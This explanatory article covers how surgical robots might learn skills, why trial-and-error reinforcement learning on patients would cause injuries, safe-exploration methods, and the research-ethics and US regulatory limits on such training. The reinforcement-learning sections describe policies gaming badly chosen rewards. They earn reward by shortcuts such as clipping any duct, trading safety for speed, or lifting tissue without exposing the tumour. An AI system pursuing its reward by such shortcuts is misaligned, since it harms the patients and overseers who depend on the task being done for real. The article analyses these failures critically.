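# How surgical robots learn, and why they cannot be trained by trial and error on patients

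## Surgical robots and the ways they can learn

A surgical robot holds and moves surgical instruments, usually inside the body and through incisions about a centimetre wide. In most robotic operations, a surgeon makes every movement and the robot copies it. Research groups would like the robot to make some movements by itself, beginning with the slow and repetitive parts of an operation, so that the surgeon can concentrate on the difficult parts. Programming those movements by hand is hard because soft tissue stretches and tears, and anatomy varies between patients. Many groups have therefore turned to machine learning, in which a program improves with practice. But the best-known way for a machine to learn a skill is trial and error, and failed attempts on a patient would injure them.

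### How a teleoperated robot works

The most widely used surgical robot is the da Vinci, sold by the California company Intuitive. The surgeon sits at a console, looks into a viewer that shows the inside of the body in three dimensions, and holds a controller in each hand. Motorised arms beside the operating table carry the instruments and an endoscope, a camera on a thin rod. A computer reads the position of the hand controllers many times a second and moves the instrument tips to match. Engineers call this teleoperation. The computer filters out hand tremor and can scale down the surgeon's movements, but it makes no surgical decisions.

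Each instrument passes through a trocar, a short tube in the abdominal wall. A straight, rigid instrument can only tilt there in two directions, turn about its own axis and slide in or out. The da Vinci's instruments have a small wrist behind the jaws, which restores much of the movement that the trocar prevents. The surgeon controls other functions with pedals under the console. On the first-generation machine, one pedal is a clutch, which disconnects the arms while the surgeon moves the controllers back to a comfortable position. Another lets the controllers steer the endoscope, and two more send electric current through the instruments to cut or seal tissue.

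Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 operations with da Vinci systems in 2025, about 18% more than the year before, according to preliminary figures from Intuitive (2026). Intuitive (2026) reported 11,395 installed systems in its results for the following quarter. Hand-held keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, is still more common. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, cite a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons did about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations without a robot, though that share has probably fallen since.

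### What the robot records

On a da Vinci, a computer is the only link between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, so it has numerical data on the whole movement. In laparoscopy, as Yee and colleagues point out, the endoscope video is the only record left after the operation. The video shows what happened to the tissue, but to repeat the operation, a robot also needs to know how the instruments moved.

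JIGSAWS, a public dataset that many groups use, shows how detailed the recordings can be. Eight surgeons used a da Vinci to perform practice tasks such as suturing, without a patient. According to *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (2026), the dataset contains 19 numbers for each of two hand controllers and two instrument arms: three for position, nine for orientation, six for linear and turning speed, and one for gripper angle. All 76 numbers were recorded thirty times a second, in sync with the video.

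*Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger effort from Chicago, in which seven surgeons each freed gallbladders from pig livers on a table three times. The dataset includes stereo video at 60 frames a second, the motion of arms and controllers at 100 readings a second, and every press of a pedal. The pedal presses matter because, without them, a recording of a hook touching tissue does not show whether the surgeon was pushing the tissue aside or burning through it.

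These recordings do not directly contain the force between instrument and tissue, so laboratories that want it must add sensors or estimate it (*An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, 2026).

Millions of hospital operations do not automatically become training data. In the da Vinci's early years, few institutions had a machine to spare for research, and reading its motion data required an agreement with Intuitive. *Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research* (D'Ettorre, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) describes the da Vinci Research Kit, which Johns Hopkins University, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Intuitive set up in 2012 to address these problems. The kit combines retired first-generation hardware with new electronics and open-source software. Laboratories with a kit can read every data stream in the robot and send their own commands to the arms at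 any level of the control system. Reading the data is enough to record surgeons, but a laboratory must also send commands to find out what a learned program does when it moves the instruments.

Forty research centres had a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) by 2021, and D'Ettorre and colleagues found 296 publications that used one, 81 of them on automation. A newer version uses parts of a later model, the da Vinci Si. Its instrument arm has a different structure, and its weight disturbs the motion in a way the old arm's did not, so *Gravity Compensation of the dVRK-Si Patient Side Manipulator* (2025) develops a new mechanical model for it. Control software for one da Vinci model therefore can't simply be reused on another.

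### Levels of autonomy

Robots vary in how much they do by themselves. The usual scale for this comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which took the idea from the levels for self-driving cars. Its example for level 3 was an artificial leg, so the surgical example at that level comes from a later review.

| Level | What the robot does | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
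| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | A teleoperated robot such as the da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains a movement while the surgeon keeps continuous control | A "virtual fixture", software that holds the instrument back from a forbidden zone |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task after the surgeon starts it | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
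| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a strategy, then carries it out once the surgeon has approved it | Milling bone to a plan that software drew up for that patient |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a human | A "robotic surgeon", in 2017 still science fiction |

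The important change comes at level 2. From that level up, the surgeon gives the robot an instruction, watches, and steps in if something goes wrong, instead of controlling it by hand at every moment.

Surgical robots on the market are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed 37,981 database records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

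Authors number these levels differently, so a claim that a robot "reached level 4" means little unless the reader knows which scale is being used. Lee and colleagues start their scale at 1, so their level 1 includes the da Vinci, which Yang and colleagues place at level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* accordingly places most commercial systems at level 0. At the upper end, *Surgery 4.0* rates robotic bone milling as level 4, while Lee and colleagues rate it as level 3.

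A robot can also operate autonomously without learned skills. The robots that already cut tissue by themselves in patients, for instance in bone and prostate surgery, follow a plan that a surgeon has approved. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA documents of only two of the 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as steering the camera, measuring distances and matching the robot's coordinates to the patient's body. Three more makers advertised machine learning that did not appear in their FDA summaries.

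### Gallbladder removal

Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, is a convenient example of what a robot would have to learn because it is common and surgeons have standardised it. The gallbladder, a small sac under the liver, stores bile. A short tube called the cystic duct connects it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood.

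The technique that Oh and colleagues recorded has eleven steps. The surgeon exposes the area and pulls the neck of the gallbladder aside, then opens the membrane over the front and then the back of Calot's triangle, the small region where the duct and the artery run. The surgeon frees the duct and then the artery from the surrounding tissue, clips both closed, and cuts through them. Finally, the surgeon peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out in a bag.

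The feared error at this stage is mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct. The two can look alike, especially when inflammation has stuck the tissues together or when a strong pull on the gallbladder has drawn the ducts into one line. If the surgeon clips and cuts the common duct, the liver's outlet is closed. Bile then leaks into the abdomen or backs up into the liver, and the patient may need major reconstructive surgery. To avoid this, surgeons spend a long time on the triangle before they place any clips, because being sure which duct they are about to clip is much harder than the clipping itself.

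Surgeons rarely injure a bile duct when removing a gallbladder. Estimates vary with the country, the period and the definition of an injury, but they are generally well below one in a hundred operations. This is a demanding standard for a robot to meet. If a robot removed 300 gallbladders in a row without injuring a bile duct, the result would only just rule out an injury rate above one in a hundred at the usual 95% confidence, and even that rate would be worse than surgeons achieve.

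### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

The program a robot learns is called a policy, and it turns what the robot senses into the next movement. For the clipping step, a policy would receive the endoscope image and the positions of the instruments, return a small movement of the clip applier, and repeat this a fraction of a second later. Policies often return several movements at once. The policy that Yee and colleagues trained to remove a rabbit's appendix outputs 1.6 seconds of motion at a time, in sixteen small steps.

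In imitation learning, a robot learns a policy from demonstrations, which are recordings of the images and instrument movements as a surgeon does the task. Training adjusts the policy until its movements are as close as possible to those the surgeon made in the same situation. This suits surgery because the robot does not need to touch anything during training, and the surgeons in the recordings already know which duct to clip. However, the basic method does not measure whether an operation went well. It scores only how closely the policy's movements match the surgeon's, so a slightly misplaced clip can score almost as well as a well-placed one.

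Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a numerical reward instead of a surgeon's movements. The designer might assign plus 1 to a clip on the cystic duct and minus 100 to a clip on the common bile duct, and training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward. This search depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. Before training, the policy does not associate the appearance of the common bile duct with a penalty. In the basic form of the method, it learns that association only after placing clips there, probably many times.

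The reward can also be wrong. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, call this the method's persistent weakness, because a policy may earn its reward by a shortcut that no clinician would accept. For example, if the designer rewards closing a clip around any tube, the robot scores as well for clipping the wrong duct as for clipping the right one.

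The setting in which a robot practices or is tested matters as much as the method. A phantom is an artificial body or organ, often a piece of silicone. Ex vivo means on tissue from a dead animal or person, and in vivo means on a living animal or person. In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) grade these settings from 1, an abstract training toy, to 5, a living body with all its natural motion. They observe that most groups work on simple silicone phantoms and rarely in vivo.

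The Chicago recordings were made on real organs but still lacked much of a real operation. The pig livers lay on a table, with no breathing or circulation, and the surgeons left out three of the eleven steps: clipping the artery, cutting the duct and artery, and bagging the gallbladder. Decay also added a difficulty, sometimes turning the liver and gallbladder nearly the same colour.

### Where things stand at the end of 2026

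No known credible report describes a learned policy controlling surgical instruments inside a person. For reinforcement learning, a systematic literature search up to March 2026 supports this claim. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies from that search and found no case of autonomous execution in a living human. There is no equally explicit finding for imitation learning, so the claim there rests on the absence of reports.

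Experiments on animal organs and live animals have gone further. SRT-H, a robot that learned from demonstrations, clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of pig gallbladders ex vivo. The appendix policy of Yee and colleagues completed the operation in three of four live rabbits, with a surgeon telling it which stage came next. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgeon-controlled robotic surgery, reasonably points out that experimental success with single tasks does not establish that a machine can manage an operation or a patient.

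In July 2026, *Nature* published a study in which humanoid robots, each five feet tall, removed gallbladders from living animals. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two operations on large non-primate mammals, one by a humanoid with a human surgeon assisting and one by two humanoids side by side. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times, and the operations took much longer than they do with existing surgical systems. Surgeons controlled the humanoids throughout, so these robots are at level 0 on the scale of Yang and colleagues, like the da Vinci.

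## What learning by trial and error would cost patients

The number of patients reinforcement learning would injure depends on how many failed attempts it needs and whether engineers can prevent the dangerous ones during training.

### The learning loop

To remove a kidney tumour, a surgeon first has to pull aside the fat that covers it, a step called tissue retraction. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, trained policies to do this with one da Vinci arm in a virtual scene. Their set-up is simple enough to show the whole loop:

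1. The policy receives the state, a description of the situation. Here the state is whether the gripper is open or closed, where the instrument tip is, where the target is, and the distance between them.
2. The policy picks an action. Along each axis, the tip moves half a millimetre forwards or backwards, or stays still.
3. The program computes a reward. It rises as the tip gets nearer to the target, and drops by 1 if the arm touches an organ or leaves a permitted region.
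4. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm updates the policy. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable, and the others become less probable. Then the loop starts again with the changed policy.

A step can be good in itself and still lead to trouble, so the algorithm also estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward that the policy can expect from there on. Schmidgall, Krieger and Eshraghian (2023), in *Surgical Gym*, give the standard equation:

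V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, R(s,a) is the expected reward for that action, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the average reward for the next action plus the discounted average value of the state that follows.

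The basic method needs failures because it has to learn R and P from its own attempts, as in the example of the clip on the wrong duct. It has to learn this way because nobody can write down exactly how living tissue will respond to a pull.

The training curves of Pore and colleagues show this. They trained some policies with the collision penalty and some without. For the first 400 rounds of training, or about 800,000 steps, the policies with the penalty received less reward because they kept colliding with things. These policies found collision-free routes to the tumour only after that.

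### How many attempts training takes

Learning the whole retraction task took about 800 rounds of 2,000 steps, or 1.6 million steps. At ten steps a second, that is 44 hours of uninterrupted practice, as long as about 267 ten-minute operations.

Other experiments, in a simulator of the da Vinci Research Kit called SurRoL, used less data. Schmidgall and colleagues report that these were limited to 100,000 interactions because collecting SurRoL data is resource-intensive. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) recorded SurRoL demonstrations of 100 steps each for tasks such as picking up a needle. At that length, 100,000 interactions amount to 1,000 attempts.

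A few hundred operations' worth of practice taught these policies only fragments of surgery, under easy conditions. The retraction policy, for instance, received the exact position of the tumour, which a real robot would have to work out from images.

Researchers also rarely train just one policy, because the result depends on the random starting settings. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained 5,000 policies to steer an endoscope through a virtual colon. Rewards reached a high level after about 400 attempts. If every policy made 400 attempts, the study ran about two million virtual colonoscopies.

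### The arithmetic of exploration

The next two calculations are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates for any real robot.

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second during a ten-minute task, or 6,000 in all. Even if it explores cautiously, choosing a random command only 1% of the time and following its policy otherwise, it will carry out about 60 random commands inside the patient.

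Most of those commands would probably be harmless, especially if each moves the instrument only half a millimetre. But if one random command in a thousand causes an injury, 60 of them create a risk of about 6% per operation, far above the rate at which surgeons injure bile ducts. The added risk would stay within 0.3% only if no more than about one random command in 20,000 were harmful. A 1% exploration rate also suits a robot that is already competent, whereas a policy that starts from random settings has no skill, so at first nearly all of its commands are arbitrary.

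For the second illustration, suppose the robot's chance of injuring its nth patient is 0.5 divided by the square root of n. The first patient faces a 50% risk and the hundredth a 5% risk. The robot must perform four times as many operations to halve the risk. Suppose also that surgeons cause the same injury in a constant 0.3% of operations.

| Operations so far | Robot's risk in the next one | Expected injuries by the robot | Expected injuries at a constant 0.3% |
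|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 9 | 0.3 |
| 2,500 | 1% | 49 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 99 | 30 |
| 27,800 | 0.3% | 166 | 83 |
| 111,000 | 0.15% | 332 | 333 |

By the time the robot matches the surgeons, after about 27,800 operations, it has injured about 166 patients, twice as many as surgeons would have. About nine of those injuries occur among the first 100 patients, where surgeons would be expected to cause 0.3.

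The last row is the best argument for learning on patients. If the risk keeps falling along the same curve, the robot's total injuries equal the surgeons' after about 111,000 operations, and every operation after that prevents injuries on average. At the 2025 rate, surgeons perform that many da Vinci operations of all kinds in less than two weeks. Someone who counts only total injuries could find that acceptable, but under research ethics, the risk to each early patient also matters. The argument also depends on the risk continuing to fall, and training can stall while the robot is still worse than a surgeon, in which case fewer injuries later would not offset the early ones.

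### Resets, delays and badly chosen rewards

Even if patients could be spared all injury, an operating theatre would be a poor place for this kind of learning.

Simulators restore the scene after each attempt. In the retraction task, every attempt began with the fat intact and the instrument at a new random starting point. A surgeon can't rejoin a cut duct to let the robot try a different cut, and the next patient has different anatomy, so the robot can never compare two actions from the same state. *Recovery RL* (2020) points out that after a serious mistake, a robot cannot collect experience or improve until someone has put the consequences right. Repairing a bile duct injury may require major surgery.

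The result of an action can also arrive too late to be useful. A bile leak may show up as pain or fever only days after the operation. The training algorithm then has one bad result and 6,000 decisions that might have caused it. Discounting also shrinks the penalty. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a penalty of 100 that arrives one minute (600 decisions) after the mistake counts for only about 0.24 when the mistake is made. A γ closer to 1 preserves more of the penalty, but then the effects of thousands of other decisions make the mistake's effect harder to identify. According to Shahid and colleagues, rare and delayed rewards hinder learning in tasks such as dissection and joining two vessels or pieces of bowel.

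Designers could reward something they can measure immediately, such as speed, but this can favour dangerous motions. Suppose a robot loses one point for every second and 100 points for an injury. A shortcut that saves 30 seconds but adds a 10% risk of injury gains 30 points and loses 10 on average, so training favours the shortcut. Most surgical reward functions are weighted sums of this kind, and Shahid and colleagues report that these functions frequently produce policies that give up safety for speed.

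Reward weights are hard to choose. In the virtual colon, for example, Corsi and colleagues gave 10 points for reaching the end and took off 0.01 for each time step in which the endoscope touched the wall, so 1,000 steps of contact would cancel out one successful finish.

The retraction reward had a different flaw. It measured where the instrument was rather than what the camera could see, which is what the surgeon needs to know. When the gripper started near the place where the fat is attached, the policy grasped the fat there and lifted it to the target position without uncovering the tumour.

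Training on patients would also be slow, because operations run in real time. *Surgical Gym* simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor and trains policies 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier surgical simulators. A single real robot would need 193 days without a break to perform 27,800 ten-minute operations. Hospitals could divide the work among many robots, but more patients would then have surgery before the policy improved. If 1,000 robots each operate once before the first update, all 1,000 patients get the untrained policy. At the illustration's 50% starting risk, it would injure about 500 of them.

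### Setting a limit on expected harm

Engineers use the term safe exploration for methods that let a robot learn by trial and error while keeping it away from harmful actions. The simplest method is to include a penalty in the reward, as in the retraction task. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) notes that penalties are easy to add to standard algorithms but make safety a "soft objective". The policy can still give up some safety for other gains, which is a particular problem in surgery, where the acceptable rate of violations may be very low.

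Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward altogether. The designer defines a separate cost, for instance 1 for each injury, and looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. A faster operation can no longer make up for an injury rate above d. Corsi and colleagues solved the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight on the cost. The algorithm maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), raising λ while the policy is over the limit and lowering it when the policy is under. The designer therefore does not have to guess the right penalty in advance.

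The constraint limits only the expected cost, which is an average over many runs. With a cost of 1 per injury and d at 0.003, a policy that injures three patients in every thousand satisfies it. In the virtual colon, each time step of contact with the wall added 1 to the cost, and d was 500. Nine colonoscopies with no contact and a tenth with 5,000 steps of contact would average 500 steps and meet that limit exactly. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint deals with expected risk over a whole run and does not guarantee safety in any particular state.

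Designers set the threshold d above zero because numerical optimisation rarely gets the cost down to exactly zero.

The limit also applies only to the policy that training is meant to produce, so attempts made during training can exceed it. The constrained method needed about 300 attempts to bring its average cost under the limit. Checking the limit on patients would be slow. Ruling out an injury rate above 1% takes about 300 operations in a row without an injury, and ruling out one above 0.3% takes about 1,000. The next update would then produce a new policy, whose injury rate would have to be checked again.

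### Tests in retraction and colonoscopy

Researchers have tried to make up for the missing guarantee by checking policies after training. The 2023 review *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* notes that the safety of a policy learned without a model of its surroundings is hard to verify. Test runs cover only the situations that come up during them, while formal verification uses mathematics to check every input within a chosen range.

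Pore and colleagues divided the range of possible states into blocks and calculated bounds on the policy's output for each block. They kept splitting the blocks until each was clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Their violation rate is the unsafe share of the range.

The policy trained without a collision penalty had an average violation rate of 27.02% across all the safety rules, compared with 3.07% for the policy trained with one. The policy trained with the penalty still exposed about the same share of the tumour. But on the side where the spine lies, its violation rate was still 24.4%, down from 91.4% without the penalty.

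The violation rate counts unsafe states even if the robot never reaches them, so it doesn't measure how often patients would be injured. In 1,000 simulated attempts, the finished policy rarely reached one. Two other results bear directly on patients. Halfway through training, the policy that ended up safest had a violation rate of 39.31%, higher than that of the finished policy trained without penalties. When the researchers penalised only some of the forbidden directions, the policy could also become completely unsafe in another. One policy kept perfectly to the left and right limits on its way to the tumour but broke a limit in a different direction across the entire range.

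Corsi and colleagues used verification to choose between policies. Their endoscope was a virtual capsule with a camera, moving at 3 millimetres a second, and the policy could steer it up, down, left or right or keep it straight. In the camera's images, a bright area usually means the wall is close. The researchers therefore wrote four safety rules, one for each direction, which forbid steering towards a very bright side.

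Policies trained with and without the constraint reached the end of every virtual colon, so they were equally good by the usual measure of success. The researchers then used verification to check the best 300 policies from each method against four rules. All 300 unconstrained policies broke the rule against steering up into a bright area, while three of the 300 constrained policies obeyed all four rules.

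The check also showed that changing a single brightness value by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to switch one unconstrained policy from a safe action to a dangerous one.

Verification was feasible here partly because the researchers had reduced each camera image to 16 brightness values. The calculation takes far more computation for full images. The rules also use brightness as a stand-in for distance, so a policy that obeys them could still push through the wall in a situation the rules don't cover.

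Both studies took place entirely in simulation. Their approach would defeat its purpose if used on patients, because verification separates safe policies from unsafe ones only after the trial and error is over. Repeating the colonoscopy study in a hospital would mean using thousands of unsafe policies on patients to get three that pass.

### What a guarantee depends on

Data alone cannot show that an untried action is safe. Two patients may look identical until the robot pulls on a piece of tissue, which then tears in only one of them. Safety on the first attempt can be guaranteed only if the robot starts with a policy that already works or a trustworthy model of what its actions will do.

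The *LS3* algorithm (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts with successful demonstrations and learns to recognise states from which the robot has completed the task before. The robot then explores only where the algorithm predicts it can return to such a state within a few steps. This safe region grows as the robot succeeds more often.

The method also needs recorded examples of what to avoid. These are scarce in surgery because surgeons seldom make the worst mistakes and, as Shahid and colleagues note, datasets contain few failures.

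Even with this head start, the robot broke its constraints during training, at rates from 0.5% to 10.7% in three simulated tasks. Some other methods had lower rates, but partly because they achieved less. In a block-pushing task, one of them broke the constraints 3.3% of the time and completed 43% of its attempts, while LS3 broke them 10.7% of the time and completed 65%. The team also trained a physical da Vinci Research Kit to guide a cable around an obstacle. LS3 broke the constraints fewer times than the other methods there and became more efficient than the demonstrations, but the task involved no tissue.

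Hu and colleagues rely on a model instead. They put a safety filter between a finished policy and the robot. The filter uses a function b(s) that is positive when the instrument is outside a no-go zone and falls to zero at the edge. For a sphere, b is the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius. At every moment, the filter chooses the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies:

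db/dt ≥ −γ b(s)

Here γ is a positive constant that sets how cautious the filter is, not the discount factor. The closer the instrument gets to the zone, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not move any further in. With the filter, violations fell almost to zero in SurRoL and on a physical da Vinci Research Kit. Without it, policies often entered the zone, in up to 100% of attempts at tightly constrained tasks such as picking up a needle.

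To apply the rule, the filter uses a model learned from demonstrations to predict how each command will change b. The proof of safety holds if the robot starts in a safe state and the model's errors stay within the bounds that the researchers measured, but the errors could be larger in a new patient. The no-go zones in the tests were also fixed spheres and cylinders in known positions, whereas a bile duct moves when the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, and inflamed tissue can hide it.

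Fan and colleagues' method does not require the boundary to be known beforehand. As Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot*, the method learns the shape of the boundary and turns an unsafe command into a movement along it, for instance around a blood vessel. According to Shahid and colleagues, this led to substantially fewer violations than penalties or ordinary constrained learning did, both in cutting and in removing damaged tissue. But the robot learns the boundary from past experience, which someone has to supply or the robot has to gather by making mistakes.

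Renedo-Alonso and colleagues avoid much of the danger by letting the policy control very little. Their robot arm holds a laparoscope, and the policy moves only the arm's elbow, to make room for the surgeon. They tested this on a real arm in a mock operating room. An exploratory movement of the elbow could bump into a nurse, but by design it does not move the laparoscope inside the patient. Because the policy does not move the surgical instrument, this approach cannot teach a robot to cut or sew.

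Explicit safety methods are still unusual in the field. Shahid and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the applied studies they reviewed included safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed with regulators in mind.

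## What research ethics and the law allow on human subjects

A research group that wanted to train a surgical robot by trial and error on patients would need approval from a review board and usually from a regulator, even if the group believed a better robot would justify the injuries and the patients were willing to take part. Both would judge the plan by principles that doctors, judges and lawyers drew up after the abuse of human subjects in the twentieth century, long before robots could learn.

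### The research ethics codes

*The Nuremberg Code* comes from the 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The first of its ten points requires voluntary consent, and several of the others apply directly to exploration. Researchers must build on earlier results in animals, avoid all unnecessary injury, and seek knowledge they could not get by other means. They may not run an experiment if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop if continuing seems likely to injure the subject.

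Letting a robot with no skill operate on patients would break that last rule in the first operation. The basic form of reinforcement learning needs bad results to learn from, so a scientist who stopped whenever an injury looked likely would stop before the policy had learned much.

The Code also excludes experiments that are "random and unnecessary in nature". This rule is aimed at experiments without a scientific purpose, so a robot that picks random commands would not break it for that reason alone. Doctors often assign patients to one of two treatments by chance, and a well-designed trial of that kind does not break the rule either. The Code allows one possible exception to its rule on death and disabling injury, for experiments in which the physicians are also the subjects, but surgeons who volunteered to be operated on by their own robot would supply only a handful of operations.

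The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, last revised in October 2024, covers medical research in general. It says that the main purpose of research is new knowledge, but that this purpose can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. With a few exceptions, it also requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one, which for gallbladder removal is an operation by a trained surgeon.

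In 1979, a US national commission set out three principles in *The Belmont Report*: respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm, and making the balance of benefit and harm as good as possible) and justice. Under the report, review committees should ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. If a study could seriously impair its subjects, the committee should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually the likely benefit to the subject.

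If a robot learning by trial and error removed a patient's gallbladder, the patient would get some benefit. But a surgeon could provide the same benefit at less risk, so the trial and error adds only risk for that patient. A hospital could not avoid review by calling the operation treatment, because under the Belmont Report any activity with an element of research should be reviewed.

### Clinical equipoise

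Doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of, but in a randomised trial they assign treatments by chance. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this is acceptable under clinical equipoise, which requires the expert community to be genuinely uncertain or divided about which treatment is better. A single doctor may suspect that one treatment is better, as long as other competent doctors disagree.

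Experts would agree that a robot that is still exploring is more dangerous than a surgeon. In the earlier illustration, it remained so for tens of thousands of operations. Experts might well disagree about how good the finished policy will be, but a patient treated during training is operated on under the unfinished one.

In a 2004 article, Charles Weijer and Paul Miller proposed judging each procedure in a study separately. Procedures meant to treat the patient must meet equipoise. Those that serve only research, such as an extra biopsy, must carry as little risk as possible, and the knowledge they bring must justify the remaining risk. If a competent robot still occasionally makes random movements to learn, those movements serve only research, because no surgeon would choose them for the patient's sake. A good average result for the whole operation would therefore not justify them.

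Equipoise allows trial and error among treatments that competent doctors might choose. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues tested a heart-lung machine on newborn babies with failing lungs. Whenever a treatment succeeded, the next baby became more likely to get it. Eleven babies went on the machine and survived, while the one baby assigned to standard care died. Critics objected that one baby is a poor comparison group. Still, an algorithm in this trial learned from patients' results by choosing between whole treatments, each of which had medical supporters.

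Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003) that requiring equipoise confuses research with treatment, and that researchers' duty is to avoid exploiting their subjects. But they too require researchers to minimise risk, so their view does little to justify training an unskilled robot on patients.

### The case for accepting early injuries

These rules put the participant first, which can look perverse to someone who counts every patient equally. As in the illustration, a robot that kept improving could eventually prevent more injuries than its training caused. If training on patients brought such a robot into use ten years earlier, refusing to allow that training would leave many people with injuries the robot would have prevented. Nobody can identify those people yet, but their injuries would be just as real. Doctors already expose some patients to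 risk for the benefit of others. Early trials of cancer drugs give patients toxic doses largely to find the right dose for others, and new surgeons learn by operating.

The argument is stronger where no surgeon is available. The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated in 2015 that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery when they needed it. For some of them, the alternative to a mediocre robot might be no operation.

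The Belmont Report leaves some room for this reasoning. It cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others, but it does not treat the rule as absolute. It allows that other people's interests may sometimes be enough to justify a risk, if researchers protect the subject's rights. So a defender of exploration does not have to reject research ethics altogether.

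A hospital may not use today's patients without their consent, even to benefit future patients. A well-informed altruist might volunteer, but the Nuremberg Code would still forbid the experiment if the researchers expected disabling injuries, because consent is only one of its ten conditions. Researchers also could not tell each volunteer what the risk is, because the robot's policy changes as it learns. If the study needed thousands of operations, researchers would have to find thousands of people who prefer the robot to a much safer surgeon.

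A second reply is that the first patients would bear an unfair share of the burden, because they would suffer most of the extra injuries while later patients got the better robot. Taken alone, this argument would rule out all medical research, in which early participants take risks for later patients. The objection is stronger when the early participants are poor. The Belmont commission noted that in the nineteenth century, poor ward patients served as research subjects while the benefits went mainly to private patients. Training a robot on people who have no surgeon, and then selling it to rich hospitals, would repeat that pattern. Choosing participants more fairly would remove this objection, but it would not make the operations safer.

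The strongest reply is that robots can learn in other ways. If a robot can learn most of its skill from recordings, in a simulator or on animals, injuring patients to teach it the same skill has no extra benefit to offset the harm. This holds even if only the total number of injuries matters. The reply would be weaker if those methods all stalled at a robot slightly worse than surgeons. There would then be a case for letting a robot that is already fairly safe refine its skill carefully on patients, but still no reason to start with an unskilled one.

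### Approval in the United States

The US rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), usually called Part 812. An investigational device exemption, or IDE, lets a company or university supply a device that the FDA has not approved for sale, so that researchers can study it in people. For a robot that learns, the process would go like this:

1. The sponsor, meaning the person or organisation that starts the study, determines whether the robot is a significant-risk device. The definition includes any investigational device with the potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. An autonomous robot that cuts near the bile duct clearly fits. For a device with less risk, a review board can usually give the go-ahead without an application to the FDA.
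2. The sponsor reports all earlier laboratory, animal and clinical tests, including unfavourable results. These must be enough to justify the study. The sponsor also describes the added risks, the measures to reduce them, and each change that it expects to make to the device along the way.
3. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research subjects, examines the plan.
4. The FDA examines it too. Unless the agency objects, the exemption takes effect 30 days after the application arrives, but the study still needs the board's approval.
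5. Once operations begin, the sponsor monitors them and reports changes and unexpected harm.

A robot that starts without skill would probably fail at the second step, because there would be no good animal results to report. It would also fail the board's test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2014) require a study design that does not expose subjects to unnecessary risk. The risks must also be reasonable in relation to the benefits for the subjects and the importance of the knowledge, and the more recent text on FindLaw, a legal information site, has the same requirement. Help for future patients can count toward the importance of the knowledge. But the board must find that a study meets every criterion, so a large future benefit cannot excuse a risk that the researchers could have avoided by training the robot elsewhere.

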